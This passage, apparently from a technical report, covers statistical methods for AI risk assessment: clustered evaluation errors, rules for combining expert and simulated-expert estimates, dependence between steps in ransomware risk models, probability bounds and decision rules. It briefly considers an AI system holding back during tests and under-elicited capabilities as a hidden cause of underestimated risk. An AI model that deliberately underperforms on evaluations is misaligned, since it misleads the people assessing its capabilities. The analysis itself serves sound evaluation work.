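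All runs in an evaluation could fail together because a tool is missing, the scoring program rejects correct answers, or the system holds back. Evaluators can check for the first two by including tasks they know the system can solve. They can also use the correlation from a similar test in which the system had some successes. Without such evidence, the cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1, which gives a bound of 9.5% in the example. Even this bound assumes that the 30 tasks are a fair sample and that nothing made them all fail at once.

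### Clustered errors and hierarchical models

If the AI system succeeds on some tasks, the results contain information about the correlation between runs of the same task. The evaluator can account for this correlation with clustered standard errors, which treat each task as one unit. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, 20 runs of each and a 48% success rate. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points if all 400 runs are treated as independent, but 7.3 points if they are grouped by task. The 95% interval widens from 43–53% to 34–63%. More runs of the same tasks would keep narrowing the first interval, but the number of tasks would limit how far the second could narrow.

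Another method is to resample the tasks, much as METR does for its time horizons, but keep all the runs of each task together. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does this for 15 tasks with five runs each, and finds that intervals that treat the runs as independent are typically about 1.5 times too narrow. By the design-effect formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between runs of the same task. Resampling is useless for an absence claim, though, because every resample of 300 failures contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.

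It is easy to ignore the grouping by mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues measure the correlation carefully, but their confidence interval formula divides by the total number of runs, as if the correlation were zero.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a hierarchical model for small tests, where the usual formula for standard errors is unreliable. Each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and a parameter d controls how much the tasks differ. The within-task correlation is 1/(1 + d), so it is 0.5 when d is 1. With the priors used in the paper, 300 failures on 30 tasks produce an upper bound of about 6%. An evaluator could report that figure, but it depends heavily on the prior for d, which can't be tested with failures alone.

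Some evaluators combine hierarchical models with early stopping. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops rerunning a task once its results look consistent, and ends the whole test when the interval for overall performance is narrow enough. This needs care when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a system that solves a task once in 50 attempts on average has an 82% chance of failing all of its first ten runs, which would make the task look consistently unsolved.

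Results from the same person are also correlated. In the laboratory trial, each participant worked on up to five tasks, and a skilled participant could succeed at several of them with or without AI. Hong and colleagues therefore included each participant's skill in the statistical model behind their pooled estimate, so that one person's results did not each count as separate evidence about the AI system.

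### Two experts and two rules

Assessors who can't measure a risk often ask experts, and then have to decide how much a second opinion adds to the first. Lohn considers two hypothetical experts, one 15% certain and the other 20% certain that AI will cause a catastrophe. If neither has any ignorance, the remaining 85% and 80% count as certainty that it won't.

Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' weights. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's weight for catastrophe meets the other's weight against it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest:

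0.03 / (1 − 0.29) = 0.042

Belief and plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

If two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%, Dempster's rule combines their estimates into 4%, which is lower than either. This makes sense if both experts started at 50% and separate evidence then moved each of them towards "no catastrophe". Together they have more evidence against a catastrophe than either has alone, and Bayes' theorem gives the same answer.

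How the remaining 85% and 80% are treated matters even more than the choice of rule. If both count entirely as ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and both rules give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1.

### When experts have read the same things

Both rules require the experts to be independent, meaning that if we knew whether the catastrophe would happen, learning one expert's opinion would not help us predict the other's. Two experts who base their conclusions on the same articles do not meet this condition. In the extreme case, an assessor who asks one expert twice and hears 20% both times gets 5.9% from Dempster's rule, even though the second answer added no information.

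Shared reading does no harm if it didn't influence the estimates, for example if it only explained the question. Otherwise the assessor should count it once. Suppose the articles alone would justify a probability of 10%, and each expert then found separate evidence that raised it, to 15% for one and 20% for the other. The odds are 0.176 and 0.25, and the odds from the articles are 0.111. Multiplying the experts' odds counts the articles twice, so the assessor has to divide by the articles' odds once:

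0.176 × 0.25 / 0.111 = 0.397

Odds of 0.397 equal a probability of 28%. This is higher than either expert's estimate because both experts found reasons to be more worried than the articles alone would justify.

If the experts have the same evidence and only interpret it differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. The assessor raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, with weights that add up to one, then multiplies the results and rescales them so the probabilities total one. For two equally weighted experts, this means taking the geometric mean of their odds, so if both give the same probability, the pooled probability is the same too. Odds of 0.176 and 0.25 give √(0.176 × 0.25), or 0.21, which is a probability of 17%.

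| What the assessor assumes about the experts' evidence | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Entirely separate, starting from 50% (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% |
| Identical (logarithmic pooling) | 17% |
| Shared articles that justify 10%, and separate evidence beyond them | 28% |

The experts disagree by five percentage points, but the choice between these assumptions changes the answer by 24 points. An assessor should therefore ask experts what they think, what they have read, and how much it influenced them.

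Logarithmic pooling has a useful property called external Bayesianity. If the experts agree on how strong a piece of new evidence is, the result is the same whether their opinions are pooled before or after updating on it. Suppose two experts put the probability of a danger at 1% and 50%, and a test result is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Logarithmic pooling gives 50% in either order. Simple averaging gives 77% if the assessor averages first and 50% if the experts update first.

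Lohn defines external Bayesianity differently, as being able to combine experts in any order without changing the result. Logarithmic pooling doesn't guarantee that. If an assessor adds experts one at a time and weights the existing pool and the new expert equally at each step, the last expert gets half the total weight.

The method also has drawbacks. A single expert who gives a probability of zero forces the pooled probability to zero, whatever the others think. If the experts have separate evidence, pooling wastes some of it.

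### SaferAI's human and simulated experts

The research organisation SaferAI asked both human and simulated experts about AI and cyberattacks (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated inputs to a risk model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, such as the number of attackers and the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. They made each estimate for AI systems at several levels of ability, defined by the hardest test task the system could solve.

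Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method. The experts first gave their best guesses and plausible ranges separately, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their estimates. The final estimates are not independent, so an assessor shouldn't combine them with Dempster's or Yager's rule. The study instead sampled from each expert's estimates in equal proportion, which preserves the experts' disagreement.

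The simulated experts were all one AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given written descriptions of five different cybersecurity professionals. Each simulated expert answered in a single round. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compounded in the risk model, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

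The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts'. Murray and colleagues say this could reflect genuine agreement or personas that were too similar to each other. The human experts were more uncertain about total risk for more capable AI systems, which is sensible when nobody has seen such systems. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

The human panel is a weak standard for comparison because it was small and consisted of whoever accepted the invitation. Some members also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Experts should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Agreement with this panel therefore doesn't show that the simulated experts' answers are accurate.

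### Do personas count as separate sources?

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, workshop participants discussed using simulated experts to replace or supplement human experts, because human experts are scarce and expensive. How much a simulated panel can add depends on how much its members' mistakes differ.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reran SaferAI's study with five personas on each of two AI systems, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study. In the first round, personas on the same AI system differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, and the same persona on different systems differed by 4.8 points. After the personas saw a summary of the group's arguments, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between AI systems fell only to 4.4 points.

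The design effect gives a rough estimate of how many independent experts such a panel is equivalent to. If we treat these differences as standard deviations, the AI system accounts for about 80% of the variance in the first round (4.8² / (4.8² + 2.4²)). With a correlation of 0.8, the design effect for five personas is 4.2, so they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. After the second round, they are equivalent to barely more than one. Two AI systems are too few for a precise figure, and any errors that both systems share would lower the equivalent number of experts further.

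Lorenz and Fritz also found an error that most of their simulated experts shared. The briefing gave the share of ransomware victims who pay and the average amount paid, and the experts had to estimate the amount. Eight of the ten simulated experts, four of the five personas on each AI system, started from the product of the two numbers, which made their estimates far too low. A majority vote would not have corrected this. The estimates moved close to the human ones after the researchers reworded the question.

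Changing the personas entirely makes little difference. For an earlier study with two human panels, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five varied personas with five uniform expert forecasters. The average estimates changed by 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 on Claude Opus 4.1, while the two human panels differed by 16.6 points.

Simulated estimates can still be accurate. When Lorenz and Fritz used the same method to predict how AI agents would score on three cybersecurity tests, the two AI systems were wrong by only about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. But the true scores fell within the simulated experts' plausible ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Agreement among experts simulated by the same system also shouldn't make the assessor more confident, because they are effectively copies of one source.

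Greater variety in the answers would not show that they are independent, because prompts can produce disagreement without adding any knowledge. In a small pilot on political discussion, *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that personas raised the initial diversity of opinion among AI systems from 7.5 to 27.7 on its scale, above the human level of about 18.8. The discussions that followed still didn't resemble human ones.

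Using several AI systems is better than using one, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by both the disagreement between systems and the spread in the first round. But differences between systems can be noise. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared simulated answers to a security survey with those of six human experts. AI systems with the same personas rarely agreed with each other or with the humans, and even one system with one persona gave answers that only partly overlapped between attempts.

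An assessor who combines human and simulated estimates should count each AI system as one source, however many personas it simulates. Suppose nine human experts each estimate 100 attackers, and five personas on one AI system each estimate 30. If all 14 estimates get equal weight, their geometric mean is 65. If the AI system counts as one source among ten, the mean is 89. Running 50 personas and weighting each like a human would lower the mean to 36, even though the analyst would have learned nothing new about attackers.

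## Dependence between the steps and factors of a risk model

Assessors usually enter experts' estimates into a risk model, which multiplies them to estimate the expected harm from an AI system's abilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". A wrong assumption about dependence can make the result several times too high or too low, even if every estimate is correct.

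### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

SaferAI's ransomware study used a method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out in December 2025. It defines risk as the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack:

expected damage = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that without AI, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $100,000 in damage, so the expected damage is $2 million a year. With AI, 60 groups each make 30 attempts a year, 3% succeed, and each success causes $120,000 in damage. The expected damage is then about $6.5 million a year, more than three times as much, although no factor has risen by more than half.

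Analysts first estimate the factors for attackers who have no useful AI, mostly from past incidents. They then link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. SaferAI used two sets of 40 hacking tasks. Experts estimate the factor at about five levels of task difficulty. Interpolating between their answers gives a curve that analysts can use to turn a new system's score into a risk estimate without consulting the experts again.

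The risk model splits the probability of success into steps. Some steps must all succeed, while others are alternatives, of which only one needs to succeed. The whole calculation forms a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends only on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. The benchmark score is at the top, with arrows to the factors it influences.

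A single simulation loop picks one expert on each pass, draws a value for each factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and combines the values. Fitting distributions is better than multiplying best guesses because plausible ranges are often lopsided. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the fitted distribution has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the lowest and highest values. If the best guess is 40 and the range is 10 to 250, the mean is 70. For three independent factors with these values, multiplying the best guesses would give less than a fifth of the product's true mean.

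The loop covers only uncertainty about the parameters. To keep the method simple, SaferAI left out the second loop of a two-level simulation, which would add chance variation from year to year. The output is therefore a distribution of *expected* yearly damage. If attackers succeed 0.1 times a year on average and each success causes $10 million in damage, the expected damage is $1 million a year, but there is about a 10% chance of losing at least $10 million in any one year. Murray and colleagues want to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but a single loop supports them only if "damages" means the long-run average.

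SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

### Why SaferAI did not use imprecise probabilities

Murray and colleagues considered belief functions and networks of credal sets. They accept that these methods represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly and keep ignorance separate from randomness, but object that the methods can require a lot of computation. They chose a Bayesian network because it is as easy to read as a tree of steps, can represent dependence, and can combine data with expert judgement.

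The objection about computation is weak for risk models this small. Expected damage rises with every factor, so if each factor is a fixed but unknown number, the bounds come from setting all the factors to their lowest values and then to their highest. Suppose the evidence for the AI case is consistent with 40 to 80 groups, 20 to 40 attempts, a success rate of 2% to 4% and damage of $80,000 to $160,000. Multiplying the lowest values gives about $1.3 million, and multiplying the highest gives about $20 million. The objection is much stronger for large networks, where finding the extremes can require searching a huge number of combinations.

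### When multiplying the steps is exact

Multiplying step probabilities does not require independence if each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

SaferAI asks its experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct chance of passing every step if attackers can't pass a step without having passed all the earlier ones. Otherwise the product can be wrong. Suppose people attempt every step regardless of earlier failures. Half of them have a skill that guarantees success at steps 1 and 3, the other half always fail both, and everyone has a 50% chance of passing step 2. Half of those who pass step 2 also pass step 3, so the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The true probability of passing all three is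 25%, because everyone who passes step 1 also passes step 3.

Evaluators often measure steps separately, for example by starting every participant at step 3 with the earlier work already done. The measured success rates are then not conditional on having passed the earlier steps. In an invented example, an attack has three steps, and 50% of people pass each one without AI and 80% with it. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing the attack rises from 12.5% to 51.2%, an uplift factor of 4.1. If the same people pass every step, it rises from 50% to 80%, an uplift factor of 1.6.

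The separate success rates can't show which figure is right. They only limit the answer to a range, given by the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

The chance of completing the attack is highest when the same people pass every step and lowest when the failures overlap as little as possible. With AI, 20% of people fail each of the three steps, so if they are all different people, 60% fail somewhere and 40% complete the attack. Without AI, half fail each step, which is enough for everyone to fail at least once. The chance of completing the attack is therefore between 0 and 0.5 without AI and between 0.4 and 0.8 with it. An assessor who knows only the separate rates can't rule out that AI reduces this chance from 0.5 to 0.4.

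Experts who estimate conditional probabilities can avoid this problem, but only if they remember that the attackers who reach step 3 are a selected group. If the same people pass every step, the correct answers for steps 2 and 3 are 100%, with or without AI. An expert who pictures an average attacker at each step would instead answer 50% without AI and 80% with it, and the calculation would produce an uplift of 4.1.

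Treating every step as either a success or a failure also hides some of the dependence between steps. Murray and colleagues note that an attacker can complete a step badly, which may make later steps harder. In some of their risk models, preparation always succeeds but varies in quality, so the models have to represent AI's help with preparation as a higher probability of success at later steps.

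### Alternative paths

When an attacker can use any of several paths, SaferAI assumes that the paths are independent:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

With three paths that each work 30% of the time, this formula gives 66%. The true figure is 30% if the same poorly defended targets are vulnerable to all three, and 90% if each path works on different targets. Positive dependence therefore makes the formula overestimate the chance of success, whereas assuming independence underestimates it for steps that must all succeed. A risk model with both alternative paths and required steps can have errors in both directions, which may not cancel.

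When each path to an outcome is unlikely to work, assuming independence gives close to the highest possible probability that at least one does. For five paths that each work 1% of the time, that probability is 4.9% if they are independent and at most 5% under any dependence. An assessor who wants a cautious figure can therefore assume independence and underestimate the probability only slightly, if at all.

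Paths may also share a step. Suppose two paths both begin with a step that succeeds half the time, and each continues with its own step that succeeds 40% of the time. Each path then succeeds 20% of the time, and treating them as independent gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. But both paths fail if the shared step fails, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 32%. SaferAI's method calculates shared steps separately to avoid this mistake. The method does not allow for paths that the analysts failed to think of. Bayesian networks usually include a "leak" probability for these, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

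### One unknown behind several steps

Steps can share uncertainty about their probabilities of success even if their outcomes are independent once those probabilities are known. Suppose an attack has five steps with the same probability of success, which analysts think is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average probability for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the five averages gives the attack a 3% chance of success. But the attack's chance of success is almost zero if the probability is 0.1 (0.1⁵) and 59% if it is 0.9 (0.9⁵). The average of those is 30%, nearly ten times as high.

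The same mistake occurs in a simulation that draws each step's probability separately. The average is then 3%, and the 59% case appears in only one draw in 32. If the simulation draws the probability once and uses it for all five steps, the 59% case appears in half the draws.

SaferAI avoids part of this problem by taking all the factors from one expert at a time. If one expert says 0.1 for every step and another says 0.9, the simulation keeps each expert's answers together and gives the correct 30%. This method would not help if each expert were unsure whether 0.1 or 0.9 applied to all five steps, because each step has its own fitted distribution and nothing in the expert's answers links them.

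The benchmark score is another source of dependence between steps. If analysts are unsure what an AI system would score, they can put a distribution on the score, and all the factors that depend on it then rise and fall together. Murray and colleagues argue that this is why conditioning on the score helps to capture correlation between steps. Conditioning can't capture a shared error in how the experts read the benchmark. If they all overestimate how useful the test tasks are in real attacks, their estimates for every step will be too high whatever the score.

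### Attempts that rise with success

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the covariance between the number of actors and the probability of success, although more people would probably attempt an attack that is more likely to work. For the number of attempts N and the success rate p:

expected successes = average N × average p + covariance of N and p

Suppose there will be either 100 attempts with a 1% success rate or 500 attempts with a 5% success rate, and both cases are equally likely. Multiplying the average number of attempts (300) by the average success rate (3%) gives 9 successes. The expected number is actually 13, the average of 1 success in the first case and 25 in the second. The difference of 4 is the covariance between the number of attempts and the success rate.

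Adding factors can make the error larger. If each success causes $100,000 in damage in the first case and $500,000 in the second, the expected damage is $6.3 million, but multiplying the three averages gives $2.7 million.

Covariance can also be negative. Attackers who make many crude attempts may succeed less often than those who prepare a few carefully, and defenders may respond to a wave of attacks by improving their security. If 100 attempts at a 5% success rate and 500 at 1% were equally likely, the expected number of successes would be 5, not the 9 obtained by multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate. With these values for attempts and success rates, the expected number must lie between 5 and 13, so assessors have a usable range even if they know nothing about the dependence.

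### Under-elicitation as a common cause

Under-elicitation can simultaneously lower every step probability that is based on an AI system's benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would dominate every other parameter in a network that included it. In their current results, they instead assume that the evaluations were accurate.

Suppose the tests imply a 30% chance of success at each of five steps, but there is a 20% chance that they under-elicited the model so badly that the true figure is 80%. Then 0.24% of attempts succeed if the tests were accurate, and 33% if they weren't. The average is 6.7%, about 28 times the figure based on the tests alone, and 97% of it comes from the under-elicitation case. Even if the chance of under-elicitation were only 1%, that case would account for more than half of the expected successes.

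SaferAI's expectation is therefore reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how much ability the tests missed. If the true probability for each step were 35% instead of 80%, a 20% chance of under-elicitation would raise the estimate by less than a quarter. An evaluator who reports the probability that elicitation failed should also say how much better the AI system might do with better elicitation.

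Errors can also be linked across separate risk models. Suppose an assessor adds up the expected damage from nine scenarios, each $10 million if the capability tests were accurate and $50 million if they under-elicited the model, with a 20% chance of under-elicitation. The expected total is $162 million whether or not the errors are linked. The probability of a total above $300 million is about 0.3% if under-elicitation occurs independently in each scenario, but 20% if one failure of elicitation affects them all. Adding more scenarios makes the total more reliable only if the errors are independent.

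### Common parents and copulas

The easiest way to handle dependence is to split the risk model into fewer steps. Experts can often estimate a larger step from what they know about how often the whole step succeeds, and their estimate then includes the dependence between its parts. Murray and colleagues avoid splits that would introduce dependence or count one cause of failure twice. But a model with fewer steps gives less information about which step AI makes easier, and that information helps defenders decide what to protect.

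If the analysts can name the shared cause, they can add it to the network as a common parent, with arrows to everything it affects. In the three-step example, suppose half of the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 10% of the time. The overall success rate at each step is 50%, but 36.5% of attackers pass all three. Suppose an AI system then raises the unskilled attackers' success rate to 70% at each step and does nothing for the skilled ones. The overall success rate at each step becomes 80%, and 53.6% of attackers pass all three.

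The uplift is 1.5, lower than it would be if the steps were independent (4.1) or if the same people always passed them (1.6). The AI system has made attackers more alike, so passing one step is weaker evidence of their chances at the next. An analyst who calculated only those two figures and treated them as limits would have ruled out the correct value.

Murray and colleagues are unclear about whether their cyberattack models include parents of this kind. They write in one place that they handle shared causes such as attacker skill this way, but in another that they left the more advanced methods out of the cyber example for simplicity.

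*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for setting risk thresholds, partly because they can represent dependence between steps, and describes them as underexplored in AI risk management. One obstacle is the number of estimates they need. Each expert in SaferAI's study already had to give 50 estimates for one risk model, and distinguishing two levels of attacker skill throughout would double that. The number also grows quickly when a step depends on more variables. A step that depends on five yes-or-no variables needs 32 probabilities unless the analysts make simplifying assumptions.

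Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback directly, because their arrows can't form a loop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists this among their limitations. If successful attacks lead to better defences, which then make later attacks less likely to succeed, analysts need a network that repeats its variables at each time step, or another kind of risk model.

When analysts suspect that quantities are related but can't name the cause, they can use a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. The analyst specifies how strongly the quantities move together, and the copula determines the rest of the joint distribution. In the three-step example, a Gaussian copula (the kind based on the normal distribution) with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of steps gives a success rate of 25% without AI and 61% with it, an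 uplift of 2.4.

Someone still has to supply a correlation for each pair of parameters, and there is rarely any data to base it on. Five parameters have ten pairs, and ten parameters have 45. Even when the correlations are fixed, the risk of a very bad year depends on the choice of copula. Suppose two factors, such as the number of attempts and the damage per success, have a rank correlation of 0.5. With a Gaussian copula, the chance that both are in their highest 1% is 0.14%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Another copula, in which the factors' ranks are identical half the time and unrelated otherwise, has the same rank correlation but gives a chance of 0.5%.

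### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Analysts can also avoid assuming a particular dependence. The Fréchet bounds cover every possible dependence between events, and probability box arithmetic does the same for whole distributions.

Suppose each of the four factors in SaferAI's formula has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its cap. The caps are 100 groups, 40 attempts per group, a 5% success rate and $200,000 per success, which multiply to $40 million. Expected damage can exceed $40 million only if at least one factor exceeds its cap, and the chance of that is at most 4%, however the factors are related. Probability box arithmetic repeats this calculation for many combinations of caps and keeps the tightest bound at each level of damage.

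When analysts have only rough estimates of conditional probabilities, they can also use bounds. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend bands that span orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities, and compare them to probability bounds analysis. According to Murray and colleagues, the paper's method multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone misuses it. If each lies between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. This range doesn't assume independence, because each probability after the first is conditional on the step before it.

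Many analysts would object that bounds computed without any assumption about dependence are too wide to use. In the three-step example, these bounds don't show whether AI helps at all.

| Assumption about the three steps | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.125 | 0.512 | 4.1 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Attacker skill as a common parent | 0.365 | 0.536 | 1.5 |
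| Same people pass every step | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Positive dependence, strength unknown | 0.125 to 0.5 | 0.512 to 0.8 | 1.02 to 6.4 |
| Nothing assumed | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |

The objection is right about estimates of uplift, because the ends of the widest range require the dependence to be completely different with and without AI, which is hard to believe. It is usually more sensible to assume that success at one step never makes success at another less likely. The uplift then lies between 1.02 and 6.4, so AI at least does not reduce success. This assumption could fail if attackers specialise, so that those good at one step tend to be bad at another.

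The objection is much weaker for claims that an attack is unlikely. If three steps each succeed 1% of the time, independence gives a probability of one in a million, while the Fréchet upper bound is one in 100. An assessor who accepts the lower figure is relying on independence to reduce the estimate by a factor of 10,000, and low success rates on the separate steps are not evidence of independence. The upper bound is valid even if one kind of attacker can pass all three steps, and it may be enough to make the decision. If it is not, the analysts need evidence on whether the same attackers pass every step, for example from a trial that follows people through the whole sequence.

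Fréchet bounds are less informative for a long chain. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of completing the chain is 35% if the steps are independent, but the bounds run from 0 to 90%. A good compromise is to use conditional probabilities or common parents where there is evidence about the dependence, and to use bounds only where there is no such evidence.

### What independence means for an interval

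Two events with precise probabilities are independent if the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities. For interval probabilities, independence has several meanings, which Couso, Moral and Walley distinguish. Suppose each of two steps has a probability of success between 0.2 and 0.8.

| What the analyst assumes | Both steps succeed | Exactly one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
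| Repetition independence: both steps have the same unknown probability, and their outcomes are independent | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.32 to 0.50 |
| Strong independence: the unknown probabilities may differ, and the outcomes are independent | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Epistemic independence: learning the outcome of one step does not change the interval for the other | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
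| Random-set independence: the weights of two belief functions multiply | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| Unknown interaction: no assumption about dependence | 0 to 0.80 | 0 to 1 |

The kinds of independence lead to different ranges for the probability that exactly one step succeeds because they allow different links between the steps. Under epistemic independence, for example, the second step could succeed 20% of the time after a success at the first and 80% of the time after a failure. Both figures are inside the original interval, so learning the outcome of the first step doesn't change the analyst's interval for the second. Exactly one of the steps would then succeed 80% of the time, which is impossible under strong independence.

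All four kinds give the same bounds on the probability that both steps succeed, and the same bounds (0.36 to 0.96) on the probability that at least one does. For a simple chain of steps or a set of alternative paths, an analyst therefore only has to decide whether to assume independence, not which kind.

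## Loss functions and decisions when probabilities are intervals

Bounds on a probability can settle a decision only when someone has also specified how bad each mistake would be. A loss function does this by assigning a loss to each action in each possible true state. With a single probability distribution, the assessor averages each action's loss over the possible states and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. With an interval probability or a p-box, each action has a range of expected losses, and the ranges may overlap.

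### Bounds on expected loss

If the loss always rises with the uncertain quantity, the edges of the p-box give the exact bounds on expected loss. The right edge, where the quantity is as large as the evidence allows, gives the highest expected loss, and the left edge gives the lowest. For example, if harm is proportional to a user's uplift ratio in the earlier trial, expected harm is proportional to the expected ratio, which is 1.08 along the left edge, 1.78 for the central distribution and 2.95 along the right edge.

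The edges swap roles if the loss always falls as the quantity rises. *Computing Expectations with Continuous P-Boxes* (Utkin and Destercke, 2009) gives the example of a machine part that costs less to replace the longer it lasts. The loss is 20 minus the part's lifetime, and the edges of the box are exponential distributions with mean lifetimes of 2 and 5. The expected loss therefore lies between 15 and 18.

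The edges can give far too narrow a range when the loss peaks in the middle. In a second version of the example, failure causes the greatest loss at a lifetime of 5, when the part is working at full capacity, and the loss is 60 − (lifetime − 5)². The two edges give expected losses of 35 and 47, but the true bounds are about 30 and 53. To find the upper bound, the analyst cuts the box into thin horizontal slices, takes the highest loss within each slice and averages these losses. The lower bound uses the lowest loss in each slice. Losses with several peaks usually need numerical optimization.

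The error can be much larger for uplift. Suppose an AI system causes accidents only among users whose ratio is between 1.5 and 2, because users with lower ratios give up and users with higher ratios know what they are doing. The two edges of the box put 10% and 15% of users in that range, but other distributions inside the box put anywhere from 0 to 98% there.

### A release decision

A developer can release an AI system as it is, or add safeguards that cost 1 unit and remove a loss of L. The loss occurs if an attacker gets material uplift, which here means a ratio above 2. The trial bounds the probability p of that at 0.006 and 0.84, if attackers resemble its participants. Release has an expected loss of pL and safeguards always cost 1, so the break-even probability is

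p* = 1 / L

If L is below about 1.2, the break-even probability is above 0.84 and release is better for every probability in the interval. If L is above about 167, the break-even probability is below 0.006 and safeguards are better for every probability in the interval. Between those values of L, the interval does not determine which option is better.

An assessor who has to choose anyway needs a further rule. Under the worst-case rule, the assessor picks the action whose highest expected loss across the interval is lowest. Under minimax regret, the assessor picks the action with the smallest maximum regret across the interval, where an action's regret at a given probability is its expected loss minus that of the best action at that probability.

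| | L = 2 | L = 2.5 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss of release | 0.01 to 1.68 | 0.02 to 2.10 | 0.06 to 8.40 |
| Maximum regret of release | 0.68 | 1.10 | 7.40 |
| Maximum regret of safeguards | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Choice using the central probability, 0.31 | Release | Release | Safeguards |
| Choice by worst-case loss | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
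| Choice by minimax regret | Release | Safeguards | Safeguards |

In this decision, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the interval, 0.423, so it switches to safeguards when L reaches about 2.4. The worst-case rule switches at 1.2, and the rule that uses the central probability switches at 3.2. All three rules favour safeguards above 3.2, although the interval alone does not settle the choice until L exceeds 167.

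The Hurwicz criterion makes the degree of caution explicit by putting a weight w on the highest expected loss and 1 − w on the lowest. An assessor who releases at L = 10 is giving the upper bound a weight of less than about 11%. For a dangerous capability, such a low weight is hard to defend without a reason to think the upper bound is implausible.

The break-even probability also shows which further study would help. At L = 2, a trial with unlimited participants would still leave the choice open, because its interval of 0.09 to 0.63 contains 0.5. Showing that the existing trial has no bias would narrow the interval to 0.10 to 0.45 and settle the choice in favour of release. At L = 20, either result would settle it in favour of safeguards. (Both intervals assume that the trial's estimates stay the same.)

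If only a gain above fivefold would cause the loss, release is the better choice for any L below about 15, because the box's upper bound on the probability of such a gain is 6.7%.

### Choosing among more than two options

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules that discard bad options without always choosing a single winner:

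- Interval dominance discards an option if its best expected result is worse than another option's worst.
- Maximality discards an option if some other option has a better expected result under every distribution in the credal set.
- E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set.

Interval dominance is easy to apply, but it ignores that the same unknown probability affects every option. Suppose safeguards remove 90% of a loss of 10 but add a fixed loss of 0.05. The expected loss is then 0.06 to 8.4 with release and 0.056 to 0.89 with safeguards. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps both options. But at any probability p, safeguards prevent a loss of 9p and add 0.05, and 9p is larger than 0.05 throughout the interval. Maximality therefore discards release. An evaluator who reports a separate range for each option should also report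 the range of the difference.

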